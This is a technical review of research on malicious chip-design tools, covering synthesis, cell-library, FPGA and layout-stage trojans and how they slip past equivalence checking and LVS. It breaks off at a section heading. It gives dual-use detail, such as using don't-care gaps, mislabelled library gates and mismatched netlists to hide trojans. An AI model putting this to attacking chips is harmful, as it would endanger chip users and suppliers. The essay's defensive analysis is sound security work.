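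In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) show that hiding a trojan may be easier than aiming it at something valuable. Their software searches very large netlists for signals that are hard to control or observe in tests, and adds trojan-like patterns there without changing the chip's normal function. The machine-learning detectors they tried failed to find these patterns. The software works without information about the chip's purpose, but a rarely active signal may have nothing to do with anything valuable, so an attacker would still need another way to find a useful target.

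An attacker could take a shortcut by targeting licensed blocks, because many companies buy the same interface block, often from Synopsys itself. A tool that looked for such a block would work much like Thompson's compiler, which looked for a login program that many machines shared. This may be the most realistic way to affect many unrelated chips with one change. It wouldn't work through the synthesis tool on blocks that arrive as finished layouts.

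The change also has to survive the rest of the project. Engineers rerun synthesis and layout as the RTL changes, and they adjust the design until every signal arrives in time, a process called timing closure. Extra gates slow any path they sit on. In the Cornell sorter, the slowest path had only 43 picoseconds to spare, so a trojan there could easily have caused a visible timing failure. A malicious tool would have to choose paths with more time to spare and choose again whenever the layout changed.

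Engineers run the tool many times, and it has no information about which run will be the last. If it inserts the trojan every time, the engineers get many chances to find it. If it inserts the trojan only in some runs, two versions of the same block may differ for no obvious reason. Late in a project, engineers also make small repairs directly in the netlist, and they look at individual gates when they do. Discovery still isn't certain, because ordinary optimization also causes many differences between runs.

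Finally, someone has to use the trojan. Roy and colleagues suggest sending the secret input over a network, which is plausible for a chip in a phone or an internet router, but an AI accelerator in a data center mostly receives numbers prepared by other software. A customer who rents the whole accelerator can choose those numbers fairly freely, while someone who only types questions into a chatbot has little control over the exact bits that reach the chip. A company that trains models on its own machines may give outsiders no access. A trojan that steals data also needs a way to send it out.

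An attacker can avoid the access problem by using a counter or a fault that is always active, but gives up control either way. A counter would go off in friendly and hostile data centers alike, and if thousands of chips failed after the same number of operating hours, somebody would investigate. A mass attack therefore looks most feasible as crude sabotage, such as making chips slightly slower or causing them to wear out early, and least feasible as spying. Such sabotage needs no secret input and very little understanding of the design.

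### Would the fear of ruin prevent it?

The main argument that a supplier would not corrupt its own tools is that discovery would ruin its business. Polian and colleagues expect that design houses would respond by writing their own tools or supporting alternatives, including open-source ones, and they consider this enough to deter at least the larger suppliers. They make a similar argument about governments. If a secret order became public, foreign customers would leave and other countries would fund their own tool companies. Knechtel and colleagues likewise call trojans inserted during manufacture very unlikely, because one discovery would destroy the foundry's business.

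This argument seems convincing for a supplier acting on its own initiative. It is weaker for a government, which would not bear most of the supplier's losses and might accept them in a serious conflict. It hardly applies to an intruder, because the damage falls on the supplier and the culprit may never be identified. Polian and colleagues make this point themselves, and it is why they worry more about break-ins than about suppliers. A rogue employee falls somewhere in between, because they risk their career and perhaps prison.

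Reputation still helps indirectly against intruders, because a supplier that could lose everything has a strong reason to protect its build system. That may not be enough, since companies with strong reasons to be careful do get hacked.

The deterrent also depends on people tracing a trojan back to the tool. Polian and colleagues observe that detection methods cannot distinguish a trojan from a synthesis tool from one in the netlist of a purchased block. A design house could rerun the tool on the same RTL to see whether the trojan reappeared. If it did not, the designers, the block's supplier and the tool's supplier could blame each other for a long time.

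### One customer or all of them

Each additional victim makes discovery more likely. Suppose each affected design house has a 5% chance of noticing and reporting something. The attacker then has a 95% chance of staying hidden with one victim, but only about an 8% chance with fifty. The 5% is invented, and design houses that use the same checks would tend to miss the same things, but a broad attack is still clearly riskier for the attacker.

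An attack on one company also avoids most of the recognition problem. An intruder who has already stolen the RTL can study it for months, choose a suitable place and write a change that works only there. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Levels of Assurance Definitions and Applications* (2022) uses "blind attacks" for attacks whose target or outcome is difficult to control precisely. An attack that made a tool alter every design it processes would fit that description.

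An attacker could also use a mixed strategy, corrupting a release that goes to every customer but altering only one company's design. The other customers would receive the malicious code, but their chips would be unaffected, so they could find it only by examining the tool, which almost nobody does. This is probably the most serious threat that a shared supplier creates. One break-in lets the attacker choose among dozens of design houses, including some whose own networks may be very hard to enter, without the risk that comes with altering all their chips.

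The attacker would still need to know something distinctive about the chosen design, such as the names of its blocks. That is much less than a full copy of the RTL, and former employees could supply it.

### Harm without an attacker

Knechtel and colleagues list hacked tools among the ways a trojan could enter a chip, but they spend more time on tools that work as intended. Their example is a circuit that splits each secret bit into three parts so that the chip's power consumption doesn't reveal it. To combine two secret bits *a* and *b*, the circuit computes products of their parts and mixes in random bits. One output contains the terms *a*₃*b*₁, *a*₃*b*₂ and *a*₃*b*₃. If the synthesis tool adds these together first, they simplify to *a*₃*b*, and the chip handles the whole secret bit *b* before any random bits hide it.

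Ordinary tools have no measure of leaked information, and Knechtel and colleagues want suppliers to add one. They also warn that a chip can leak even when the tool accounts for security, because small differences in delay affect when each signal arrives.

An attacker who corrupted a tool to make the same change wouldn't need to add a trojan or understand the rest of the chip. The change would weaken only designs that use this kind of protection, and the attacker would still need to measure the chip's power consumption.

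### How surveys and official programmes treat tools

Research on hardware trojans has mostly concentrated on foundries and purchased blocks, and Polian and colleagues complained that it had largely ignored malicious tools. *Ten years of hardware Trojans* (Xue, Gu and colleagues, 2020), a survey written from the attacker's point of view, includes malicious tools as one of seven scenarios. *Trojan-Resilient NTT* (2026) names compromised design tools as a source of trojans and warns that they could also disable the tests. *CITADEL* (2026) assumes that the designer and the foundry are trustworthy and that the attacker is the company that integrates the system, and its threat model doesn't mention the tool supplier.

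This assumption is reasonable in a paper about one kind of attack, but it can mislead readers when official guidance adopts it. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, rates the danger from attackers who work together, using a scale from 0 to 10. A designer, an integrator and a manufacturer who cooperate to insert trojans score 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The paper treats design tools only as something the designer uses. The framework's stages come largely from Areno's paper, which did list malicious design tools as a threat.

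The US National Security Agency (NSA) takes attacks on design tools more seriously. Its guidance on programmable chips, *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), lists an attacker who substitutes a modified design suite as a separate threat. The agency has also published a catalogue of 18 categories of threat to custom chips, which include AI accelerators. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* names design software as one of those categories. Rambus, a company that sells chip security products, dates the catalogue to 25 August 2026. The catalogue was released with a report on best practices for the first of three planned levels of assurance.

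## Experiments with malicious synthesis tools and cell libraries

Researchers have tested some of the attacks in these threat models by modifying an open-source tool or editing the files that commercial tools read and write. None of the experiments on ordinary chips altered the code of Design Compiler or Cadence's Genus, because the suppliers keep that code secret. The results are still useful because the main question is whether later checks would detect a change, which mostly doesn't depend on which program made it.

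### Extra work for idle hardware

A high-level synthesis tool assigns operations to clock cycles, and operations in the same cycle need separate hardware. The circuit therefore gets enough adders and multipliers for its busiest cycle, and some of them sit idle the rest of the time. Basu and colleagues give the example of a small digital filter that has two adders and two multipliers, although only two of its cycles need more than one of these units.

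A malicious tool can assign a second calculation to the idle units. When a trigger arrives, the result replaces the filter's real output. The filter takes no extra cycles and needs only a few more registers and about 10% more control logic.

Basu and colleagues built this attack into Bambu, an open-source high-level synthesis tool, and ran it on programs from two public benchmark collections, including audio compression and a Fourier transform. When a particular sequence of inputs activates the trojan, the circuit gives plausible but wrong results. Otherwise, its results and speed stay the same.

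The study reports the extra area inconsistently. Its text gives a maximum of 13%, not counting memories, and an average below 5%, but the axis of the chart that shows these results ends at 3%. The average is consistent with either the 13% maximum or the chart. The discrepancy may not matter much for detection, because a design house has no clean version of the circuit to compare with and could mistake even 13% extra area for a mediocre result from an uncompromised tool.

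The second experiment targeted AES-192, a version of AES that processes data in 12 rounds. The circuit contains the hardware for one round and a counter that controls how many times the data passes through it. Once triggered, the altered counter counts up by two instead of one, so the data goes through only six rounds. Basu and colleagues cite earlier work in which cryptographers could recover the key from eight rounds or fewer. The change added less than 2% to the circuit's area. But anyone decrypting the data with a correct chip would get nonsense, so the attacker could probably leave this trojan on only briefly.

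Equivalence checking doesn't catch either trojan, because both are already in the RTL that it uses as its reference. Checking the RTL against the original C program is harder, since a C program has no clock cycles or state machine to compare with the circuit's. Basu and colleagues mention a method that compares a record of the circuit's behaviour with a record of the program's, but it is part of the high-level synthesis tool, so it isn't independent. Monitoring circuits have the same weakness if the suspect tool generates them. Arithmetic blocks may be easier to check. *Tackling the Complexity Problem in Control and Datapath Designs with Formal Verification*, a conference presentation, lists a type of tool that compares such blocks with their specification.

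Basu and colleagues rate the impact of these attacks as high. This seems fair for blocks that engineers write in C, but the attacks can't reach the rest of the chip. The team couldn't test them on the Arm Cortex-M0, the small commercial processor used in many of their other experiments, because they had no C version of it. The market records don't show how much of an AI chip comes from high-level synthesis.

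### A state machine with one state to spare

A malicious logic synthesis tool has less freedom, because the equivalence checker compares the tool's netlist with RTL that the tool didn't produce. But the RTL doesn't always fully specify the design.

Basu and colleagues illustrate this with a state machine, a circuit that moves between a fixed set of states depending on its input. Theirs has three states, A, B and C, and two one-bit registers that store the current one. Two bits have four possible values, so one value is spare. With an arbitrary choice of values, the machine looks like this:

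| Current state | Stored bits | Next state if the input is 0 | Next state if the input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00 | B | Not specified |
| B | 01 | Not specified | C |
| C | 10 | A | Not specified |
| Spare | 11 | Not specified | Not specified |

The RTL specifies the output for three of the eight cases. The synthesis tool must choose the output for the other five, because real gates always output a 0 or a 1. A non-malicious tool chooses whichever values make the circuit small or fast.

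Where the RTL leaves a state machine's behavior open, a malicious synthesis tool can choose behavior that helps an attacker. In one version of the attack, an input of 0 in state B takes the machine straight back to state A. Normally it can get from B to A only through state C, so if a chip checked a password in C, this shortcut would skip the check. In another version, the tool turns the spare state value into a new state, D, and connects it to the others through transitions that the RTL left open.

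Neither version needs an extra register. Each adds 14% to the area, which in a circuit this small is probably only a gate or two. Everything the RTL does specify still works.

### Would equivalence checking notice?

Engineers can write an X in RTL for a value that doesn't matter, often called a "don't-care". A simulator treats the X as unknown, while a synthesis tool may set it to 0 or 1. *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security* (Fern, 2016) describes experiments in which equivalence checking missed malicious changes to these unspecified values. Fern and two colleagues first published the experiments in 2015.

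Fern's simplest example is a block that processes four bits of data according to a two-bit control signal. One control value passes the data through, another inverts it and another combines it with a secret key. The remaining control value has no purpose, so the RTL sets the result to X, meaning unspecified. Fern changed the block so that this value sends the key to the output. Cadence's equivalence checker, Conformal, found nothing wrong when Fern compared the original RTL with the altered RTL or with an altered netlist.

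The altered block still does everything its specification requires, so neither a better checker nor testing every possible input would have caught the trojan. This makes it quite different from a trojan that hides behind a rare trigger.

The larger example is a processor for elliptic-curve cryptography with more than 300,000 gates. During one step of its calculation, the RTL does not specify whether the circuit writes to certain registers, and one of those registers feeds an output. Fern used this gap to put bits of the key on the output during that step. The final result was still correct, so a test that checked only the result would have passed.

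The processor's RTL contains 538 unspecified bits. For each one, Fern's analysis compared two versions of the design, one with the bit set to 0 and one with it set to 1, to test whether the difference could ever reach an output or a register. It showed that 231 bits were safe and 35 were definitely dangerous. The other 272 were possibly dangerous, because the difference might get through only in states that the circuit never enters. A commercial code checker later cleared 39 of these bits.

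Fern found the processor's weak point by reading the code and wrote the trojan by hand, so the experiment shows that the check can fail, but not that a tool could find such a weak point in an unfamiliar design. An attacker could still automate part of the search, because Fern's analysis also produces a list of gaps worth exploiting.

Basu and colleagues reply that the example is unrealistic. They say that commercial RTL doesn't normally assign X, because simulations of the RTL and the netlist would then disagree, and that ordinary code-checking programs find any X that remains. They add that such a change passes the equivalence check only if the checker is set to treat X as a free choice. They rate the impact of malicious logic synthesis as low.

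The argument about settings is doubtful. In sujittikekar1's thread *help needed* on Cadence's user forum, a reply explains that Conformal's usual settings don't report changed don't-cares when comparing two versions of RTL, "which is OK for most people". A stricter option reports them. The thread is more than 17 years old, so the defaults may have changed. But YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation* describes a similar rule for the open-source checker EQY, which accepts a netlist if its behaviour is compatible with what the RTL allows. A paper on X values by the processor designer Arm likewise distinguishes checks for consistency from checks for strict equality.

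The strict option is also awkward for checking a netlist, because a netlist contains no X's. A strict check would presumably report every gap that the synthesis tool filled, honestly or not. Basu and colleagues expect the checker to notice that the altered three-state machine can't go from B to C on an input of 0, which the RTL had left possible. But an honest synthesis tool also has to choose one next state and rule out the others.

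Their argument about coding rules is better. If the RTL specifies every case, the synthesis tool has no gaps to fill, and any sound checker should flag an added transition as an error. But commercial teams may not follow such a rule everywhere. Fern notes that designers have used don't-cares for decades to save area, and replacing them all in the elliptic-curve processor's control unit made that unit almost 8% larger. Specifying only the dangerous ones would probably add less area.

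Banning X's may not solve the whole problem either, because don't-care conditions can also arise inside the logic from the way gates are connected, even if no engineer writes an X. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Why You Should Care About Don't Cares*, hid trojans behind these internal conditions and report that the trojans also pass equivalence checking. Dai and Yavuz, in *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions*, developed a method that searches RTL or a netlist for suspicious transitions without needing a clean design for comparison.

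The low rating also depends on the synthesis tool and the checker not working together. Basu and colleagues say the attack is possible only if they do, and that the checker would just need to treat X as a don't-care value. A supplier that makes both tools could easily arrange this and easily excuse it, since some engineers choose that setting anyway.

### A library that makes the wrong gate look cheap

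A synthesis tool gets all its information about gates from the cell library. *SynFuzz* (Saravanan, Patnala and colleagues, 2025) showed that an uncompromised tool can produce a bad netlist if the library contains false information.

In one experiment, researchers took an open cell library for a 45-nanometre process and changed the entry for a two-input AND gate, listing it as an OR gate with a smaller area than the real OR gates. They then set the synthesis tool to minimise area, so it used the mislabelled gate wherever the design needed an ordinary OR. The physical gate was still an AND, so a chip made from this netlist would calculate wrong results.

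The test circuit was the arithmetic unit of the or1200, an open-source processor. The original version had 439 standard OR gates of the most common type, and the new version had none. The reported area fell from 13,914 to 13,526 square micrometres, but only because the library understated the area of each of the netlist's 598 altered gates by one square micrometre. With the gates at their true size, the unit would be about 1.5% larger than the original.

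Almost any simulation with correct models of the gates would expose this attack, because so much of the arithmetic is wrong. Saravanan and colleagues also made a more selective version that altered only the part of the processor that chooses which data to send to the calculating units. The altered part sometimes forwards data from the wrong register, but it has the same number of gates (1,056), area and power consumption as the original.

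Saravanan and colleagues report that their malicious processor passed Conformal, but they don't give the checker's settings or say which library it used. This omission is serious because a checker needs a description of each gate to work out what a netlist does. If Conformal read the false library, it would have treated the altered gate as an OR and found no mismatch. If it read a correct library, it should have found an AND where the RTL required an OR. The first explanation seems much more likely, and would mean the check failed because it wasn't independent.

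This suggests a fairly easy precaution, giving the equivalence checker a copy of the library obtained by a different route. It would also help against a synthesis tool that changed its gate descriptions internally. It wouldn't help if the supplier's original was false, because both copies would contain the same error. Engineers may not notice such an error by looking, because libraries often arrive in a compiled format that people can't read.

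### Comparing the netlist with the RTL by fuzzing

*SynFuzz* also describes a defence of the same name, which is a fuzzing program. Fuzzing means feeding a program or circuit large numbers of semi-random inputs to provoke errors. The program sends the same inputs to simulations of the RTL and the netlist and compares the outputs. It records which gates have switched, then changes the inputs to try to switch the others. An engineer investigates any mismatch by hand.

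The program can also repeat the comparison with a different synthesis tool, a different library, or both. If a mismatch disappears when only the library changes, the library is the most likely cause. This test is useful because engineers have no trusted reference version of a library to compare it with.

Saravanan and colleagues found seven new mismatches: three in the or1200, two in the PicoRV32 processor, one in a MIPS processor and one in an RSA encryption circuit. In the RSA circuit, two parts of the design drove the same register, and the netlist produced no encrypted text. The team describes all seven as synthesis bugs but reported them to the maintainers of the designs, which suggests that at least some of the faults were in the RTL rather than the synthesis tools.

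The fuzzer also detected ten known bugs in the open-source synthesis tool Yosys. Several came from optimizations that changed the circuit's function, such as incorrect simplification of bit shifts. Design Compiler and Genus produced correct netlists from the same code, but this is only mildly reassuring because the test cases came from Yosys's public bug list. A fair comparison would also need code known to trigger bugs in the commercial tools, whose bug lists are mostly private.

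In larger processors, 12 hours of fuzzing reached 67% to 70% of the gates by the program's own measure. The or1200 has 64,190 gates, so roughly 21,000 went untested. The simulations also ignored delays, so they couldn't find timing faults.

Saravanan and colleagues present their fuzzing method as more robust than equivalence checking and say that Conformal missed the bugs it found, though they give little detail about the Conformal runs. Equivalence checking is probably more robust against hidden trojans, because fuzzing tests only a sample of inputs and could easily miss a trigger that activates on one 64-bit value. Fuzzing is more likely to catch errors that are always present, such as the false OR gate, as long as the simulator uses correct models of the gates.

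### Trojans inside the gates

In July 2026, four of the same researchers published *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, which describes software that puts trojans inside the library's gates, so the netlist doesn't change. The software looks for gates that rarely receive a certain combination of inputs and confirms that the combination can occur. It then adds a small circuit inside the gate that corrupts the gate's output after a chosen sequence of these rare events.

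The team tried this on four designs: a serial port controller, a SHA hashing circuit, the standard test circuit s38584, and an AES encryption circuit.

| Design | Gates | Extra area with 10 altered gates | Extra area with 20 altered gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial port | 1,990 | 1.82% | 3.63% |
| SHA | 7,309 | 1.15% | 2.31% |
| s38584 | 9,785 | 0.87% | 1.51% |
| AES | 160,756 | 0.03% | 0.05% |

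The percentage is tiny for AES mainly because the design is large. Each altered gate still adds the area of roughly four to eight average gates, which is a lot to hide inside one gate.

None of the detection methods found a trojan in any of the four designs. The team tried up to 100,000 random inputs, two methods that generate tests for rare events, machine-learning detectors and a commercial equivalence checker. The result is less serious than it sounds, because the equivalence checker and the machine-learning detectors did not examine what the attack changed. The checker compared two netlists that the attack had left identical, so it was bound to pass, and the detectors examined only the structure of the netlist.

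The experiment also assumes that the synthesis tool is trustworthy and that the attacker is the library supplier or the foundry, so it isn't direct evidence about malicious tools, although Synopsys sells libraries as well. A library supplier normally doesn't see a customer's netlist, which the software needs to find rare events. A library also contains one master copy of each type of gate, so altering it would change every gate of that type on the chip, not just 20 selected ones. A foundry has the finished layout and could alter individual gates, which makes it the more plausible attacker here.

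### Checking the library gate by gate

Both library attacks work only if nobody compares the gates' descriptions with their transistors. This comparison is manageable because a library is much smaller than a chip. One library that Basu and colleagues used with Design Compiler has 177 types of gate. Libraries for the newest processes are probably larger, but a design house needs to check each release only once and can then use it for many chips.

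To check a gate, engineers extract its transistors from the layout, work out what the circuit does and compare this with the description in the library. A gate with four inputs has only 16 input combinations, so a program can test them all. The false OR gate would fail immediately. The hidden trojans would also be conspicuous in most types of gate, because they need memory to track a sequence of events and an ordinary AND or OR gate has none. A trojan inside a register would be harder to find, because registers normally store data.

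According to Cadence's *Logic Equivalence Checking*, one version of its commercial Conformal software tests whether RTL models perform the same functions as the corresponding transistor circuits. Cadence's *Conformal Equivalence Checker* says the product can also compare RTL with the final netlist used for LVS, including custom-designed logic. A design house with a Synopsys library could therefore check that library with a competitor's tool.

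The design house needs the complete layout of each gate, not just an outline, to check what the gate computes. It also has to make sure the library it checked is the one that ends up in the chip, since someone could swap the files later. The check doesn't reveal false timing data, and a foundry could still alter a gate during manufacture, after the design files had passed every check.

### Attacks on FPGA tools

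Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips that customers configure after manufacture by loading a file called a bitstream. Researchers can therefore test a malicious design on an FPGA without paying a foundry to make a chip.

*Malicious LUT* (Krieg, Wolf and Jantsch, 2016), from a team at TU Wien in Vienna, describes an attack that uses two corrupted FPGA design tools. The synthesis tool adds a piece of logic that is harmless but carries a hidden mark, and the program that writes the bitstream finds the mark and makes the logic malicious. In the team's example, a protected instruction then runs without the administrator rights it should require. Clifford Wolf also wrote Yosys. EEJournal covered the work in its 2017 article *3 Tales of Hardware Hacking*.

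This trojan needs no rare trigger. *Malicious LUT* explains that the design remains formally equivalent to the engineer's code until the last tool writes the bitstream, after which the trojan is always active. EEJournal points out that the added logic exists only in the computer's memory, so closing the tools between synthesis and the final step could remove it. Checking the bitstream itself would be more reliable, but FPGA makers generally don't publish the format.

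Later work suggests that even this check might not be enough. *Malicious Routing* (Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner) describes a trojan that got past verification of the bitstream by staying disconnected until someone programs the FPGA. *Analysis of Attack Surfaces and Practical Attack Examples* (Sunkavilli, Zhang and Yu) describes a simpler approach, in which the researchers edited the files that open-source FPGA tools pass to one another. One toolchain, VTR, stopped when two files did not match but continued when the researchers changed both in the same way. With another, SymbiFlow, they made an AES circuit on a real board leak its key.

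The Vienna attack is the most relevant to ordinary chips, because a supplier of both synthesis and layout tools could pair them in the same way. Design houses have a better chance of catching it than FPGA customers do, since they can read the layout file and extract the circuit from it with another company's software.

### From laboratory circuits to AI chips

The largest circuit in the main experiments is Fern's elliptic-curve processor, which has 300,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, Nvidia's Rubin processor would have about 280,000 times as many gates. The practical gap is somewhat smaller. Engineers design such a chip in blocks and repeat many of them, so a synthesis tool never handles the whole chip at once.

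Some of the results should apply to chips of any size. An equivalence checker that uses infected RTL or a false library as its reference will accept the wrong circuit, whether that circuit has a thousand gates or a billion. The extra area also gets easier to hide as the chip grows. But some defences get harder to use. Fern couldn't calculate exactly which states the elliptic-curve processor could reach, and a modern accelerator has far more states.

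The experiments are much less informative about whether an attacker could choose a useful target. The researchers generally knew their designs and picked the targets themselves. Several of those targets were encryption circuits, which are easy to recognise. None of the studies had a malicious tool find a valuable target in an unfamiliar AI accelerator. The tools also didn't have to keep a trojan in place while engineers spent months changing the RTL and rerunning synthesis.

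The researchers also typically ran only a few checks on a finished example, while a company making an expensive chip has a large verification team that simulates the same blocks for months. That team would almost certainly find the false OR gate, but it might well miss a don't-care that leaks a key, because the chip would pass every test of its intended behavior.

A more convincing experiment would run a modified synthesis tool on several unfamiliar designs and have separate teams repeatedly revise them, using their own checking software and libraries. It would be expensive and would probably need the suppliers' cooperation, since they have the source code of the most important tools.

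## Experiments with malicious layout, timing, verification and test tools

Layout comes after synthesis, so fewer checks follow it. A layout tool also decides things that a netlist doesn't describe, such as how far apart two wires run. Most published experiments on tools at this end of the process come from Basu and colleagues. They looked at layout tools, model checkers, timing analysers, test-pattern generators and the programs that choose which signals to record when engineers debug a finished chip.

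### Crosstalk and weak power

A voltage change on one wire disturbs the wires next to it, an effect called crosstalk. If a neighbouring wire's voltage should stay constant, it gets a short false pulse. If both wires change at once, the neighbour's signal arrives early when they change in the same direction and late when they change in opposite directions. Layout tools normally keep sensitive wires away from busy ones. A malicious tool could place them side by side, and the chip might make timing errors even though all its gates and connections were correct.

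Basu and colleagues tested malicious layout on eight designs, including the Cortex-M0 and an AES circuit, using Cadence's Encounter. They didn't have Encounter's source code, so they simulated the malicious part with their own script. The script marked some areas of the chip as off limits, which forced wires to detour alongside other wires. In all eight designs, this increased the number of wire pairs whose coupling exceeded 0.2 picofarads. Such pairs might cause errors, but the team didn't show that any of the designs would compute a wrong result.

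Their second attack weakens the power supply. Power reaches the gates through a grid of wires on several layers, joined by vertical connections called vias. Removing vias raises the resistance, so nearby gates get a lower voltage, switch more slowly and may fail. The team removed 38 pairs of power vias from the Cortex-M0's layout and measured the effect with PrimeRail, a Synopsys tool. The voltage map, which had been mostly blue and green, now had yellow and red patches where the supply was weak.

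PrimeRail, a sign-off tool, detected the problem, and a signal-integrity check would also detect the crosstalk. Both attacks therefore work only if the sign-off tools check a different version of the design from the one sent to the foundry.

Basu and colleagues rate the impact of these two attacks as medium. If the faults appeared only in chips from one extreme of the manufacturing process, the design house and the foundry could adjust the process and accept a small loss. The attacker would therefore have to cause failures across the whole range, which would presumably lead someone to examine the layout more closely.

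### The two-netlist argument

The paper's most important claim is about how a layout tool could get a changed design past sign-off. It goes like this:

1. After routing, the layout tool holds the finished design in its own database.
2. From this database it writes one netlist, which engineers use for timing analysis and for the equivalence check against the RTL.
3. It writes a second netlist, together with the layout file, for the layout-versus-schematic check (LVS).
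4. Engineers assume that the two netlists describe the same circuit, because both come from the same database. Nobody compares them.

A malicious layout tool can keep the first netlist clean and put a trojan in both the second netlist and the layout. The equivalence check passes because it reads the clean netlist. LVS passes because the layout and the second netlist contain the same trojan.

The trojan could be one of the state-machine changes that researchers had proposed for malicious synthesis tools. A layout tool receives only gates, but it could work out the state machines from them using code similar to that already in equivalence checkers. Basu and colleagues give this attack a high rating and the synthesis version a low one because the equivalence checker examines the synthesis tool's netlist but would never examine the layout tool's.

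They didn't build this attack, so the high rating depends entirely on whether their description of design flows is right. The best evidence that someone can add a trojan this late is Perez and Pagliarini's *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2021). They used the procedure engineers follow for small late repairs and needed a little over an hour. They then had a 65-nanometre chip made with four altered encryption circuits, each leaking its key through its power consumption. The attack worked on every sample they tested. Their attacker, though, works at the foundry and gets the layout after LVS has finished. A malicious layout tool still has to get past LVS, and there seems to be no later published experiment that tested this by modifying a layout tool for ordinary chips.

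### Recovering a netlist from a layout

One defence would be to extract the circuit from the layout file and compare it with the original netlist. Basu and colleagues considered this, but wrote that no software could convert a GDSII file into a netlist. Taken literally, this was already wrong in 2019, because every layout-versus-schematic (LVS) tool does most of that conversion.

In *ReGDS*, Rajarathnam, Lin and colleagues used an LVS tool to extract a list of transistors and connections from a layout without the real reference netlist. The tool first builds this list by applying a set of rules to the shapes in the layout, then compares it with the reference netlist. It writes out the list even if the comparison fails. The team therefore gave the tool a dummy reference, which could be as small as a single inverter, let the check fail and kept the list.

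Their own software then looked for groups of transistors that matched gates in the cell library. It recovered the complete gate-level netlist for circuits of a few hundred to millions of transistors. They wanted to show how much a dishonest foundry could steal, but a design house could use the same method on its own layouts. They also call theirs the first complete framework for converting GDSII to gates, so Basu and colleagues may have meant that nobody sold a program for the whole conversion.

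Other researchers start from the physical chip, which is much harder. In *Reversing the Clock* (2026), a team strips a chip layer by layer, photographs each layer with an electron microscope and rebuilds the layout and netlist from the pictures. The team finds where it has misread the pictures by looking for obvious errors, such as two gates driving the same wire. *SoK* (2026) surveys two decades of this kind of work.

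Comparing a recovered netlist with the RTL is the harder part, because the netlist's registers have no names and the equivalence checker has to work out which register in the code each one corresponds to. For *Assured Trust Through RTL to GDS Formal Equivalence* (2015), Mannos, Michnovicz and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories extracted a netlist from the layout file of a 32-nanometre test chip with 3,087 registers. Two of the three equivalence checkers they tried proved that the netlist matched the RTL.

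For three more designs, the Sandia team scrambled an existing netlist to imitate extraction. OneSpin's EC-ASIC verified all three, including a production chip with 8,627 registers. The team doesn't name the other two checkers. One failed on all three designs, and the other failed on the two the team tried it on. So a design house couldn't assume the checker it already owned would work. All three designs were small compared with an AI accelerator.

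Commercial products had done part of this for even longer. Electronic Design's *Formal Verification Tools Check SoCs Down To Transistor Level* (2002) described two tools from Verplex that checked a design from the RTL to the final netlist for LVS. One of them was Conformal, which Cadence now sells. Conformal's XL version also accepts a transistor-level netlist extracted from the GDSII file, but the basic version doesn't make this kind of comparison. Synopsys' *ESP datasheet* describes a program that compares transistor circuits with Verilog, the language of most RTL, though it seems aimed at custom circuits rather than complete chips.

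### When the gap exists and how to close it

A design house can close the gap by using the same netlist for both checks, without having to recover one. The equivalence checker compares the netlist with the RTL, and LVS compares it with the layout. If the layout tool leaves its trojan out of the netlist, LVS finds the extra transistors in the layout. If the tool includes the trojan, the equivalence checker finds that the netlist no longer matches the RTL. This catches the trojan as long as neither checker is compromised and the trojan doesn't use behaviour that the RTL leaves unspecified.

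Some design flows already seem to work like this. In the flow that Mannos and colleagues call traditional, place and route produces a single netlist. Engineers check it against the netlist from synthesis, which they have already checked against the RTL, and LVS compares the layout with the place-and-route netlist. Hammer's *Place-and-Route*, the manual for a framework from Berkeley, also lists only one gate-level netlist among the layout tool's outputs. Such a flow would leave nothing uncompared, as long as someone runs the equivalence check on that netlist.

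Other flows do have the gap. According to mflowgen's *Route, Postroute, and Signoff*, Innovus writes three slightly different netlists. The one for LVS leaves out filler cells, which fill empty space and would cause false errors. Another leaves out capacitors that would slow transistor-level simulation. The third, judging by its file name, is for Synopsys's simulator VCS.

mflowgen's *Layout-vs-Schematic (LVS)* tells users that a passing LVS result means the layout matches the netlist on which they run their gate-level tests. It warns that this link breaks if they run design-rule checking and LVS on different layouts. The link also breaks if they run LVS and the tests on different netlists, which is apparently what the standard files lead them to do.

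A chip design can have several netlists for ordinary reasons. LVS generally needs the power and ground connections, while logic checks can do without them. In *import physical verilog netlist in Virtuoso*, a thread on Cadence's user forum, oAwad quotes the explanation of an Encounter option that adds these connections for LVS. OpenLane's *Tcl Commands* describes a plain netlist and an optional one with power pins. A difference between two netlists is therefore no sign of an attack, and engineers have little reason to investigate it.

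Closing the gap takes little effort in these flows too. Engineers can run the equivalence check on the LVS netlist instead of the other netlist, or compare the two netlists with each other. The second comparison is routine, and Siemens lists checking one gate-level netlist against another as a standard use of its equivalence checker, *FormalPro*. A design house could also write a short script to remove the filler cells from the netlist it has already checked.

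The layout tool doesn't have to prepare a special transistor-level file for LVS. *From translator to powerhouse* (ElManhawy and Abd El-Hady) describes the Siemens program that turns an ordinary Verilog netlist into the transistor-level reference that Calibre uses. ocdcpro lists both an LVS check with Netgen and an equivalence check with Yosys in the open-source LibreLane flow, so closing the gap there only requires giving both programs the same circuit. Someone should also confirm that the files didn't change between the two checks.

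### What a netlist comparison can't catch

Basu and colleagues suggest comparing the two netlists as a defence against the crosstalk and power attacks as well, but this seems mistaken. Moving two wires closer together doesn't change what they connect, so the netlists could be identical. Removing some of the vias in a power grid doesn't disconnect anything either, as long as other vias remain. LVS should detect a gate that is completely cut off from power, but only if its reference netlist is correct and includes the power connections.

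For these attacks, it matters whether the electrical checks read the same shapes that the foundry will print. In the open-source flow described in Silicon Sprint AUC's *Module 4*, the tools calculate wire resistance and capacitance, analyse timing and check the power supply before writing the GDSII file. Design-rule checking and LVS come afterwards. A program that wrote different shapes into the GDSII file could therefore get past all the electrical checks.

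As a partial safeguard, that flow has two programs, Magic and KLayout, each write a GDSII file, and a later step compares the files. This would probably expose one corrupted program, but not a layout tool that had given both programs a bad design. A stronger check would be to repeat the wire calculations, timing analysis and power analysis on the final GDSII file with another supplier's software.

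### A model checker that stops early

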